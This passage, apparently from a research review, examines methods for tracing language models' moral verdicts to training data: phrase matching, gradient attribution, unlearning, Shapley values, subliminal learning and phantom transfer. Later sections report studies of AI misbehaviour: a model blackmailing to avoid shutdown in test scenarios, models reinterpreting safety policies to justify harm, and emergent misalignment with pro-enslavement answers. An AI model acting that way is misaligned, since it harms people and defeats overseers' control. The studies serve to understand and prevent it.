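### Searching for copied phrases

Farid and colleagues mainly asked whether models judge moral dilemmas differently in different languages. On dilemmas that people had judged separately in each of six languages, the models agreed with people most in English (a score of 0.75 out of 1) and least in Hindi (0.32). To examine the training data's role, the researchers ran OLMoTrace on OLMo-2-32B's answers.

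OLMoTrace finds exact matches with an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with 4.6 trillion positions, this takes only about 42 checks. Farid and colleagues used this method to match stretches of each answer, merged the matches, and used BM25, the keyword formula, to score the matching documents for relevance.

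A match can be trivial. If the model writes that honesty "has to be weighed against" kindness, the search might return a court ruling on legal costs that contains the same five words.

The search covered 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to a Chinese benchmark, and 970 answers to a benchmark available in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In the English answers, about 3.1 percent of the tokens matched retrieved training text word for word. The overlap was similarly low in the other languages and nearly identical for correct and incorrect judgments. Of the documents matched to English answers, 96.4 percent came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from midtraining, a short stage that follows it, and 2.8 percent from post-training. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from varied training text rather than reproducing it.

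### Why low overlap doesn't settle the question

The conclusion is probably right, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it. It does count against the idea that a model assembles its moral explanations from long copied passages, but a model can copy a judgment without copying the words. "Telling your friend you like her haircut does no harm" and "there's nothing wrong with complimenting a bad hairstyle" make much the same point, yet a model that had memorized one and produced the other would show almost no overlap.

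The percentage also depends on how long a match must be to count. Almost any three-word phrase occurs somewhere in trillions of tokens, so if such short matches counted, nearly everything would overlap. It would be useful to compare the model's figure with the overlap for new answers that people wrote to the same questions. If that overlap were also about 3 percent, the model's figure would reflect how often English phrases recur and would be weak evidence of memory.

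Farid and colleagues found that the matches were mostly in the intermediate reasoning, not the final decision. We should expect this even from a model that had memorized its verdicts, because a decision such as "permissible" is too short to make a distinctive match. The search therefore mostly measured matches to the explanation, which may have different sources from the verdict. Searching the training data for the questions would also help. Two of the benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, are public and older than the model. If the training data contained a question and its answer, the model could recall the answer and then explain it in new words.

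Pretraining supplied nearly all of the documents, so its 96.4 percent share of the matches is little evidence that the model's morals come from there. Post-training supplied only about one document in 1,800. If matches fell on documents at random, post-training would account for about 0.05 percent of them, but its actual share was about 50 times that. This doesn't show that post-training is the source either, because, as Farid and colleagues point out when discussing the other languages, post-training data contains explanations written in the style of a model's answers. It may therefore match the phrasing wherever the moral content came from.

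The comparison between languages has a similar problem. About 97 percent of the web pages matched to English answers were in English, and 89 percent of those matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese. Exact matching makes this almost inevitable, since an answer in Russian can't match an English sentence word for word. The matches therefore don't show that the model learned its Russian moral judgments from Russian text. A phrase search would miss influence across languages, such as the effect of English passages on Korean and Turkish replies that Grosse and colleagues found.

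Farid and colleagues argue that similar moral reasoning emerges from different training text in each language. Their evidence for similar reasoning is that explanations by Qwen-3.5-27B leaned toward utilitarianism in five of the six languages. But the answers they traced to training text came from OLMo-2-32B. To support the argument, they would have to show both similar reasoning and different training text in the same model.

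Like OLMoTrace's developers, they acknowledge that a match is not a cause. Finding causes takes a method that uses the model itself.

### Scoring regions instead of documents

Matlin and colleagues applied TrackStar, the gradient-based method described earlier, to Olmo 3 7B. They consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores over regions of the corpus. Classifiers gave each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, and each combination of topic and format is a region, for a total of 576. A forum post asking whether to tell a friend the truth about her scarf would probably belong to the region for social life and question-and-answer forums. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents per region, or about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion unique documents in the model's pretraining data.

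Averaging reduces random error. If the error in a single score had a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the average of 10,000 independent scores would have a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.005. A few extreme documents could still make an average unstable, but TrackStar's scaling to unit length limits how high any one score can go.

Averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole region the same way, such as inflated scores for short texts. Averaging can also hide real influence. A forum region contains posts that excuse white lies and posts that condemn them. If their effects on the verdict canceled, the region would score near zero even though the model had learned from both.

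A regional average also cannot detect copying, because one memorized post would be lost among 10,000 others. The method is suited to finding what kinds of text support a general skill.

### The regions behind social reasoning

Matlin and colleagues compared four benchmarks. SocialIQA contains questions about everyday social situations, such as how someone is likely to feel or what they will do next. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The other two are sets of exam questions from MMLU, a large benchmark, with one set on the social sciences and one on STEM.

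SocialIQA drew on different regions from the other three benchmarks. Its scores across the 576 regions had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. Even the social science questions had a pattern of scores much more like that of the science questions than that of SocialIQA. This suggests that knowing facts about society and understanding a social situation depend on different text, which is encouraging for tracing moral judgment by region.

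The region with the highest score for SocialIQA was labeled "Literature, Customer Support" and consists largely of short questions and answers of the kind found in book clubs. Its average score for SocialIQA was 16 standard deviations above the mean of all regions, while its average score for the social science questions was 7.3 below. Matlin and colleagues explain that a negative score means the region's gradients oppose the benchmark's, not that the text is harmful.

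The high scores of the book club documents may not mean that the model learned social reasoning from them. These documents average only 245 words, so a bonus for short texts may have raised their scores. But length can't be the whole explanation, because many regions with even shorter texts did not rank near the top.

A better objection is that the region is tiny, with about 34,000 documents, or one in 32,000 of those the researchers classified. Its average score is high, but a much larger region with a lower average can contribute more in total. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the scores by the amount of text, technical writing and tutorials made the largest positive contributions. The region with the highest average is therefore different from the ones that contributed most in total, and "the source of social reasoning" could mean either.

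Of the 20 regions with the highest averages for SocialIQA, ten contain conversation or personal writing, and ten contain documentation, tables or similar material. Industrial documentation, which ranks second, may help the model follow a question with several answer options, which is useful on any multiple-choice test.

### Unlearning as a check

A region's score is only a prediction. To test these predictions, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which continues training a finished model until it has supposedly lost the effect of chosen documents. Their method computes one gradient on the documents to forget and another on a broad sample of text to keep, scales both to the same length, and combines them:

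$$g = \frac{g_{\text{keep}}}{\lVert g_{\text{keep}}\rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert}.$$

A training step against $g$ lowers the loss on the text to keep and raises it on the text to forget. Training normally stops once the model predicts the forgotten documents no better than the original model predicted shuffled versions of them.

For each topic, the researchers made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and measured how much accuracy it lost. They compared this with the loss from forgetting random documents on the same topic. They repeated the test with three random seeds, for 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it forgot the high-scoring documents than when it forgot the random ones.

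| Benchmark | Median extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA is clear but modest compared with the original model's accuracy of 80.3 percent. The effect is weak on STEM and indistinguishable from zero on social science. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's results page, reports that the random sets had 1,000 documents each, five times as many as the high-scoring sets. That would make the SocialIQA result more impressive, but the first version of the paper gives the two sets the same size.

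Unlearning documents can affect a model differently from retraining it without them, which matters for claims about sources. The 200 documents make up about one six-millionth of the corpus, and if the developers had removed them before pretraining, accuracy on SocialIQA would almost certainly have been the same. Unlearning them lowers accuracy because the model becomes worse at a whole kind of text, and answering the questions evidently depends on some of the same abilities. The drop is evidence of this overlap in the finished model, but the model could have acquired those abilities from other documents.

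The test is also less independent of the scores than it looks. Raising the loss on a document $z$ by a small step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on a question $q$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

TrackStar computes this same product, with corrections for curvature and scale. High-scoring documents are therefore nearly the ones we would choose if we wanted unlearning to damage the benchmark, and the mathematics predicts success for small steps. The failures on the other benchmarks are more informative because they show that the scores can be poor predictors even of what happens when someone changes the finished model, perhaps because unlearning takes many steps and the approximation holds only for small ones.

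The latest version of the study adds two other open models, Comma v0.1 7B and DCLM-Baseline-7B, each with its own pretraining corpus. Matlin and colleagues report that unlearning was selective on both, but that the influential regions differed with the model and its corpus. The general approach therefore seems to work on other models, but claims about particular regions don't carry over. A finding that literature supports social reasoning in Olmo 3, for example, doesn't show where Claude or GPT models acquired theirs.

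Few groups have the computing power to repeat the work. The analysis of Olmo 3 used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or more than four years on one H200, a powerful data-center GPU. Computing the documents' gradients took 20,000 of those hours. At the same rate, computing gradients for the entire corpus would take over 4 million GPU-hours.

### The moral benchmarks

In an appendix, Matlin and colleagues scored the same regions for several moral benchmarks. ETHICS covers everyday judgments and several moral theories, MORABLES asks for the moral of a fable, and MoralExceptQA asks when it is acceptable to break a rule. They also grouped MMLU questions on morals and the humanities. They first checked whether the model could answer the questions, because there is little point in tracing an ability the model lacks.

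| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU morals and humanities | 1,652 | 53.3% | 25% |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 63.5% | 50% |
| ETHICS, without the justice questions | 17,263 | 56.6% | 50% |
| ETHICS, justice questions | 2,704 | 42.6% | 50% |
| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0% | 20% |

The model would score 56.6 percent on ETHICS if it could answer about 13 percent of the questions correctly and answered the rest at random. On the same assumption, it could answer under 8 percent of the MORABLES questions and about 38 percent of the MMLU questions. Matlin and colleagues therefore treat the MMLU set as their main moral evidence, give the others less weight, and use the justice questions only as an example of failure.

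Current models can handle ETHICS. Farid and colleagues report English scores of at least 0.77 out of 1 on every part of it for models told to reason step by step. Olmo 3 7B had to answer directly, so a different model or prompt might have left more for attribution to explain.

An attribution method can assign influence scores even when the model lacks the ability being tested. The scores here measured influence on the probability of the correct answer, whether or not the model would have given it. When the model gets a question wrong, a high score therefore marks text that would push it toward the right answer, which is almost the opposite of text that led to the answer it gave. Even the justice questions, on which the model did worse than chance, have a full list of influential regions.

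The highest-ranked regions have little to do with morality. The researchers ranked regions by the average score of all documents in a region and, separately, by the scores of only those documents that made the top-ranked lists.

| Benchmark | Highest average, all documents | Highest average, top-ranked documents |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU morals and humanities | Literature, customer support | Travel, news from organizations |
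| MoralExceptQA | Social life, documentation | Software development, tutorials |
| ETHICS | Industrial, documentation (without justice) | Adult content, customer support |
| MORABLES | Politics, legal notices | Software development, spam and ads |

Changing how the scores are summarized replaces the help pages of pornography sites with industrial manuals. A real source of the model's ethics should not depend so heavily on the choice of measure, so the original result is weak evidence that the model learned its ethics from those help pages.

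These regions may help with tests in general. Documentation about politics had a positive average on all 12 social and moral tests compared, with a mean of 3.47 standard deviations, but its mean on the science benchmarks was slightly higher, at 3.57. One adult-content tutorial strongly supported six different tests, including ones on pronoun reference, negotiation and the morals of fables, and it seems unlikely that any moral lesson would help with all six.

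The design would also tend to miss text that pushes verdicts in one direction, because Matlin and colleagues averaged the gradients of all of a benchmark's questions into a single query. In ETHICS, the correct answer is sometimes that an act is wrong and sometimes that it isn't, so an advice column that makes the model more lenient would help on some questions and hurt on others, and these effects would partly cancel. The averaged query mostly finds text that helps the model tell right from wrong across many cases or handle the format. The ability to tell cases apart matters for reason-tracking, but explaining why the model excused a particular white lie requires a query about that verdict.

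The taxonomy also has no topic for ethics. Philosophy falls under literature, religion is a separate topic, and family and friends fall under social life. Moral teaching is spread across all of these and more, so no regional average isolates it. None of the 20 highest regions for ETHICS (again without the justice questions) was about religion or social life. The results for MoralExceptQA look more plausible, since three of its top six regions are about social life, but it has only 148 questions, and its top region has only 436 documents.

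Matlin and colleagues did not run unlearning tests on the moral benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from ToMBench, which tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Some of its questions test whether a model can recognize hints and social blunders, skills someone would need to judge a tactful lie. Making the model forget documents about social life lowered its accuracy on three such kinds of question by about 12 percentage points on the main measure, after subtracting the drop caused by a control. Making it forget documents about science had almost no effect.

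This effect is much larger than the one on SocialIQA, although it comes from only nine combinations of question type and random seed, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 21 points. But the attribution scores had not predicted it. Social life ranked only in the middle of the 24 topics by influence, and the correlation between the topics' rankings by influence and by damage was about zero. Someone using the scores to choose one topic to test would probably have picked the wrong one. The scores could be just as misleading on the moral benchmarks, so the top regions there are at most candidates for an unlearning experiment.

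A better study of moral verdicts could reuse the stored gradients of the sampled documents, which HCAI-Lab has released. Preparing queries for the original benchmarks took only about 20 GPU-hours. A researcher could build a contrastive query from many white lies, score the same documents again, and regroup them by what they say about lying. Unlearning the top groups would take more compute than the scoring, but without it the new scores would be as uncertain as the old ones.

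## Whether a widely supported verdict has a source at all

Some moral norms appear in almost every part of a training corpus. Preachers, novelists, judges and people on forums all condemn falsely praising a friend's business plan and letting her lose her savings. If a developer deleted any one of their texts and retrained the model, it would almost certainly still condemn the lie. So the verdict may have no source among the documents, or its source may be many documents together, which testing one document at a time would miss.

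### One label in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people judge a particular lie and 600 of them answer "wrong". A model whose only parameter is its estimated probability of "wrong" fits these labels best at 0.6. Removing one of the 600 labels lowers the estimate to 599/999, or about 0.5996. Each of the 600 has the same tiny effect, so a researcher who left them out one at a time would never see the verdict change. But removing 300 of them together lowers the estimate to 300/700, or about 0.429, and the model then leans toward "not wrong".

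Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more causes than it needed. If two people's stones hit a window together and either stone would have broken it, the window would still have broken without one of the throws. Testing each throw by whether the outcome would have been different without it therefore suggests that neither person broke the window, although somebody clearly did. The labels are a slightly different case because none of them is enough by itself, but any 401 of the 600 would have outvoted the 400 people who disagreed. A leave-one-out effect measures the difference made by removing one training example, so it can miss causes in the same way.

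### Adding up single scores

Adding up the scores of all the labels in a group understates the effect of removing many labels at once, as in the earlier example with 400 labels. Here, removing 300 "wrong" labels lowers the estimate by 0.171, but the summed scores predict a drop of only 0.12. The verdict flips after 201 labels are removed, rather than the predicted 251.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores on real data. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples, then retrained a simple classifier without each group. The summed scores were often far from the true effects, and usually too small, but they ranked the groups accurately, with correlations of 0.89 or more. This makes them useful for finding which group matters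 most. However, Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the pattern fails, and their classifiers had a single best set of parameters, which a language model does not.

The sum can also miss a group's effect entirely. Imagine a model that answers "wrong" only if it has trained on more than 50 of 100 relevant documents. Removing any one of the 100 changes nothing, so the single effects add up to zero, but removing 50 reverses the answer. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that with such a threshold, a group's average effect can exceed the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. They chose a threshold because networks seem to need a certain number of related training examples before they classify an unusual case correctly.

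Single effects add up more accurately when measured in log-odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of "wrong" follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as relevant documents accumulate, its log-odds follow a straight line, and the single effects add up exactly. The verdict score is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so it shares some of this advantage. The sum can still fall short of the combined effect. In the example with 1,000 labels, removing 300 lowers the log-odds by 0.69, while the 300 single effects add up to only 0.50.

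When Saunshi and colleagues tested trained networks, sums of single effects worked best for examples the network confidently got right or wrong, and much worse for examples near the boundary between two answers. If language models behave the same way, summed scores will be least reliable for contested verdicts, such as the one about the scarf.

### Dividing the credit between groups

Instead of adding up scores, a researcher can measure a group's effect directly by training a model without it. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, defines group attribution this way, with groups such as artistic styles, and uses unlearning to avoid retraining for each one. But two groups can stand in for each other just as two documents can. Here are invented verdict scores for the lie about the business plan, where a positive number means the model leans toward "wrong":

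| Training corpus | Verdict score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.20 |
| Without advice columns | 1.15 |
| Without sermons | 1.10 |
| Without either | 0.20 |

Removing the advice columns costs 0.05 and removing the sermons costs 0.10, so neither seems to matter much. Removing both costs 1.00.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's earnings among its members, deal with this by averaging a group's contribution over all the subsets of other groups it could join. With $n$ groups, the value for group $i$ is

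$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v_{S \cup \{i\}} - v_S\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all the groups and $v_S$ is the verdict score of a model trained on the groups in $S$ plus the rest of the corpus. The fraction gives every size of subset the same total weight. In the table, the advice columns add 0.90 to a corpus without sermons and 0.05 to a corpus with them, for an average of 0.475. The sermons get 0.525 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 1.00.

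Shapley values therefore give credit to sources whose removal would barely change the score, so they don't predict the effect of removing a source. Deleting the advice columns, which have a Shapley value of 0.475, would lower the score by only 0.05. The values also depend on how the researcher defines the groups. Splitting the sermons by religion, for example, would change how the credit is divided.

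The main obstacle is the number of models that have to be trained. Two groups require four training runs, but the 24 topics that Matlin and colleagues used would require 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, even before repeating runs to average out noise. Sampling some of the subsets reduces the computation, but can still take a huge amount. Saunshi and colleagues note that an earlier project needed around a million trained models to fit a linear formula for the effects of individual examples. Exact Shapley values are realistic only for a handful of large groups and a small model.

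### Removing artists from an image generator

The best evidence that single items stop mattering as datasets grow comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) examined how much a generated picture would change if the model had never seen a particular training image, person or artist. Retraining a model for every possible omission would have taken far too much computation, so they built one from which they could delete training data exactly.

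Their model averages the predictions of several smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. Suppose there are six, and each artist's work goes to a different set of three. This allows for up to 20 artists. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off the three models that trained on her work. Every other artist has a different set, so at least one of the remaining models has trained on their work. Twelve models, with each artist's work going to six, would be enough for 924 artists.

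Dai and Gifford then regenerated the picture from the same random noise, once for each possible omission, and recorded the largest change. They did this for 24 of these combined models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest change shrank steadily as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or what the pictures showed. The same was true when they removed everything by one artist or every photograph of one person.

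The effect of a removal shrank as the dataset grew even when the removed share stayed the same. Dai and Gifford tested this by dividing a set of handwritten digits at random into 96 parts and always removing one part, however many images it contained. The trend therefore doesn't arise only because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They also retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch and found the same trend. This second check compared only 256 images with 1,024, so it doesn't rule out that averaging several models makes the output of the larger ones unusually stable.

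In *When AI art has no author*, the WebWire press release about the study, Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. This is reasonable for single pieces, but it doesn't show that the output has no source in the data. If it did, the same reasoning would show that none of the 600 labels had anything to do with the verdict "wrong".

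Dai and Gifford say that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger subsets of the training data, and that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many influential items at once. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports such a test. For each of 60 generated images, the researchers removed the 1,000 training images ranked most influential, retrained the model, and found the new version of the image significantly distorted.

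This result may carry over to text. Dai and Gifford suspect that single items stop mattering because the features a model needs are repeated throughout its training data, in which case other kinds of models should show the same effect. They didn't test this, but the effect seems likely for common moral norms, which people have restated in far more documents than the study had images. It is less likely for a strange dilemma that only a few people have written about. Even large image generators occasionally produce near-copies of a training image, at a rate of about one in a million, and a language model could similarly repeat one writer's opinion on a rare question.

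A generated picture can change slightly and still look the same, but a slight shift in probability can reverse a verdict that is almost evenly balanced.

### Data that doesn't resemble the verdict

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the relevant documents can be about an unrelated subject. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* gives the example of a "teacher" model that likes owls. A "student" model trained on the teacher's output comes to like owls too, even if that output is only lists of numbers and a search of it for owls would find none.

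The usual explanation is that the teacher and student began with the same parameters, so imitating the teacher on any task also makes the student more like it in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the effect in two open models to a single direction in their internal activity. The instruction that makes the teacher like owls acts much like a push in that direction, and the student learns a similar push from the numbers.

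Each list carries very little of this signal. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that each list moves the student's preference by 0.01 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. Across 40,000 lists, the average total shift would be 400 units, with random variation of 200, so the preference would be likely to show. But a single list from the owl-loving teacher would score higher than one from an ordinary teacher only 50.3 percent of the time. Ranking individual lists would therefore be almost useless for finding the source of the preference, even though the lists together caused all of it.

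Subliminal learning matters for moral verdicts because developers now train many models on text that other models wrote. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) cites one study that found the effect only with a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Human writers also don't share a model's starting parameters, so subliminal learning wouldn't explain what a model learns from advice columns.

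A related effect, called phantom transfer, doesn't need shared parameters. A biased teacher model answers ordinary questions, a filter removes every explicit mention of the bias, and models from other families still acquire the bias when trained on the remaining answers. Jürß and Liò found that they could often identify the subject of the bias from the dataset. They turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, subtracted the vectors of answers from unbiased models, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they had an unbiased version of the same teacher for comparison and 0.46 when they didn't. They stress that the bias's signature is a property of the whole dataset rather than of any one answer.

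Their method detects a subject but not an attitude toward it, so a dataset that favored honesty might look much like one that opposed it. It also tended to find a general category, such as religion, when the bias was toward Catholicism.

In *GhostBusters*, a research post from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda study the same problem for traits that a model inherits from its teacher. They cite earlier experiments in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another through ordinary responses, even after researchers had filtered out the obvious examples. Using phantom transfer as a test case with a known answer, they report that they can identify the hidden trait without being told what to look for. They think simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when a behavior is obvious from the documents,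 and that the hard cases are those where the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

If a model learned to excuse white lies this way, it might have done so from responses about spreadsheets and recipes. Deleting every response about lying wouldn't help, but replacing the teacher model might. Google DeepMind found this pattern for blackmail in an artificial test scenario and for the confusion about dates described earlier.

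### Many small sets that are each enough

Narrow training data can also change a model's answers to unrelated moral questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they first reported in 2025. After they fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The training data was visibly bad, but it contained none of the views the model expressed.

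In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to deal with an annoying neighbor. Another model judged about 45 percent of its replies misaligned, up from less than 5 percent before fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues used attribution to estimate which examples caused the change, and checked the estimates by retraining.

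Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that figure. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. So the scores do reflect real differences between the examples. But Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples. Even when they chose these at random, the model became slightly more misaligned than with the full dataset.

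This is overdetermination in a real language model, and it is closer to the two stones than to the vote. Many different sets of 295 examples are each enough to produce the behavior, so removing one set leaves plenty of others. A researcher who only removed data would conclude that the most influential fifth accounted for about 5 of the 45 percentage points. Training on a small set by itself shows how much that set can do, and removing the set does not.

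Which examples were influential also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and education advice. Paulo and colleagues couldn't say what made an example influential. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than using the scores.

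### Genres, authors and communities

Defenders of tracing can argue that even if no single document is the source of a model's verdict, a genre, an author or a community of writers might be. Similarly, someone who says she learned tact from Jane Austen doesn't mean she learned it from one sentence, and she would probably be just as tactful if her copy of *Emma* had been missing a page.

This reply needs limits, because any verdict has a source if the group of training examples is large enough. Dai and Gifford point out that one could always attribute an output to the entire training set. They ask whether a smaller group would work, and their results suggest that a single artist or person is too small. A genre of text is more promising, partly because it is larger and partly because removing it could take out a kind of content that the remaining data lacks. Removing all advice columns would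 remove a way of discussing friendship that may be rare elsewhere, whereas when Dai and Gifford removed a random 96th of their digits, the rest of the data still contained the same kinds.

The amount of text a group contributes may be a poor guide to the group's importance. In one case study, Koh and colleagues compared the crowdworkers who had written examples for a language-understanding dataset and found no correlation between a worker's influence and the number of examples the worker had written. The experiments with teacher models also suggest that researchers should group text by author as well as by subject, since changing the author sometimes works when deleting text about the subject doesn't.

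Unlearning can't settle whether a genre is the source of a verdict, since it starts from a finished model. A researcher would have to train models without the genre:

1. Divide the corpus in advance into a few large groups, such as advice columns, religious teaching, fiction, news and forums.
2. Train a small model from scratch on every combination of groups, filling the gaps with neutral text so that every model trains on the same amount. Five groups give 32 combinations, or 160 training runs with five repeats to average out noise.
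3. As a control, remove random documents of the same total length as each group.
4. Measure the verdict score on many versions of the lie, along with questions that test whether the model still understands what a friend, a lie and a loss are.

If removing advice columns changed the verdict much more than removing the same amount of random text, and the model still understood the cases, that would be strong evidence that the genre was a source. If removing either advice columns or sermons alone had little effect but removing both had a large one, as in the table above, the verdict would have two sources that could replace each other. Because the design includes every combination of the five groups, it would also give their exact Shapley values. If the effect depended only on how much text was removed, and not on its genre, the norm would be spread too evenly for any of these groups to count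 as its source. The researcher could then try grouping the text by author or community.

No one appears to have published an experiment like this on moral verdicts. It would be feasible with models as small as those used to study grammar, if they could give coherent verdicts.

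## What a traced source would have to show about tracking reasons

Suppose a laboratory finds the source of its model's verdict on the lie about the scarf and confirms it by retraining. The source could be lists of verdicts without reasons, texts that argue about lying, preference labels that rewarded a pleasant tone, or text with no obvious connection to lying. None of these findings alone would settle whether the verdict tracks reasons, because knowing what a source contains doesn't establish what the trained model responds to.

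### One set of data, two lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then on identical transcripts in which an assistant stated its preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions, neither of which a reader could have predicted from the cheese transcripts alone.

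The transcripts weren't the whole source. Attribution that covered every stage of training might also have found the explanatory documents, which do predict the difference. But Li and colleagues knew which value each copy had learned only because they asked about subjects that the cheese data didn't cover.

The same thing could happen with white lies. Suppose a set of labels marks lies about a scarf, a haircut and a burnt dinner as "not wrong". One model might learn that kind lies are fine, and another that lies are fine if they don't harm the friend. Both lessons fit every label, and the models would agree about the scarf. They would disagree about someone who falsely praises the business plan out of kindness.

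Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found that language models whose moral judgments resemble people's can still attribute different motives. Two groups of people and five language models read about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. Most of the models ranked the physician's character much as people did. Reporting the fraud raised character ratings by 1.23 points in one group of people, and it raised every model's ratings too.

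The models differed from people on motives, however. People rated the whistleblower as no more eager to help others than the silent physician (a change of −0.01), while every model rated the whistleblower as more eager, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in the whistleblower (+0.66), while the models' hostility ratings changed only slightly or inconsistently. In four of the five models, hostility was less closely linked to the judgment of character than it was in people.

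This doesn't mean the models judged badly, since the whistleblower may well have wanted to help. Wu and Dreher also point out that ratings collected at the same time can't show how anyone reached a judgment. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a model and a person who agree on a verdict are responding to the same features of the case. Even if a model's favorable verdict turned out to come from human essays defending whistleblowers, the model might have learned something different from what the essayists had in mind.

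### Four possible findings

A list of bare verdicts gives a model no reasons to learn, so finding one at the top of the ranking suggests that the model copied its verdicts. Two studies give this inference some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions in invented scenarios, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant's responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on the reason for a behavior also carried over to new situations better than training on examples alone in small models,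 including one trained to express concern for animals where relevant.

Both studies measured how models behaved, not how they judged other people's acts. A list of verdicts can also teach a model which reason matters, even if the list contains no argument. Suppose it labels lies to a friend about a scarf, a haircut and a dinner as fine, and lies about a bad investment, a suspicious mole and a violent boyfriend as wrong. The most natural rule that fits these verdicts is that what the friend could lose matters. Or the list might only bring out a sensitivity the model already had, as human labels may have done for the base models that Alizadeh and colleagues studied.

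Texts that argue from consequences, consent or trust look much more promising. An essay might say that false praise could cost the friend money, that she asked for an honest opinion, or that she will stop believing compliments. A model could learn from such essays what to look for in a new case, as models seem to learn procedures from worked math problems. Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on documents about a set of safety rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their own policies to justify harmful actions. In one model, explaining the values behind the rules lowered the rate of this from 20 to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length lowered it only to 12 percent.

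However, a model can learn to write moral arguments without learning to make moral judgments. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about Claude's constitution might memorize the text without internalizing it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* argues that alignment training produces outputs that only superficially resemble mature moral judgment. If a corpus contained a thousand essays on white lies that all discussed trust and consequences and then concluded that the lie was harmless, a model trained on them could raise the same considerations about the business plan and reach the same conclusion. The essays might also be the source of only the model's explanation, not its verdict, since Farid and colleagues found that matching text was concentrated in a model's explanations.

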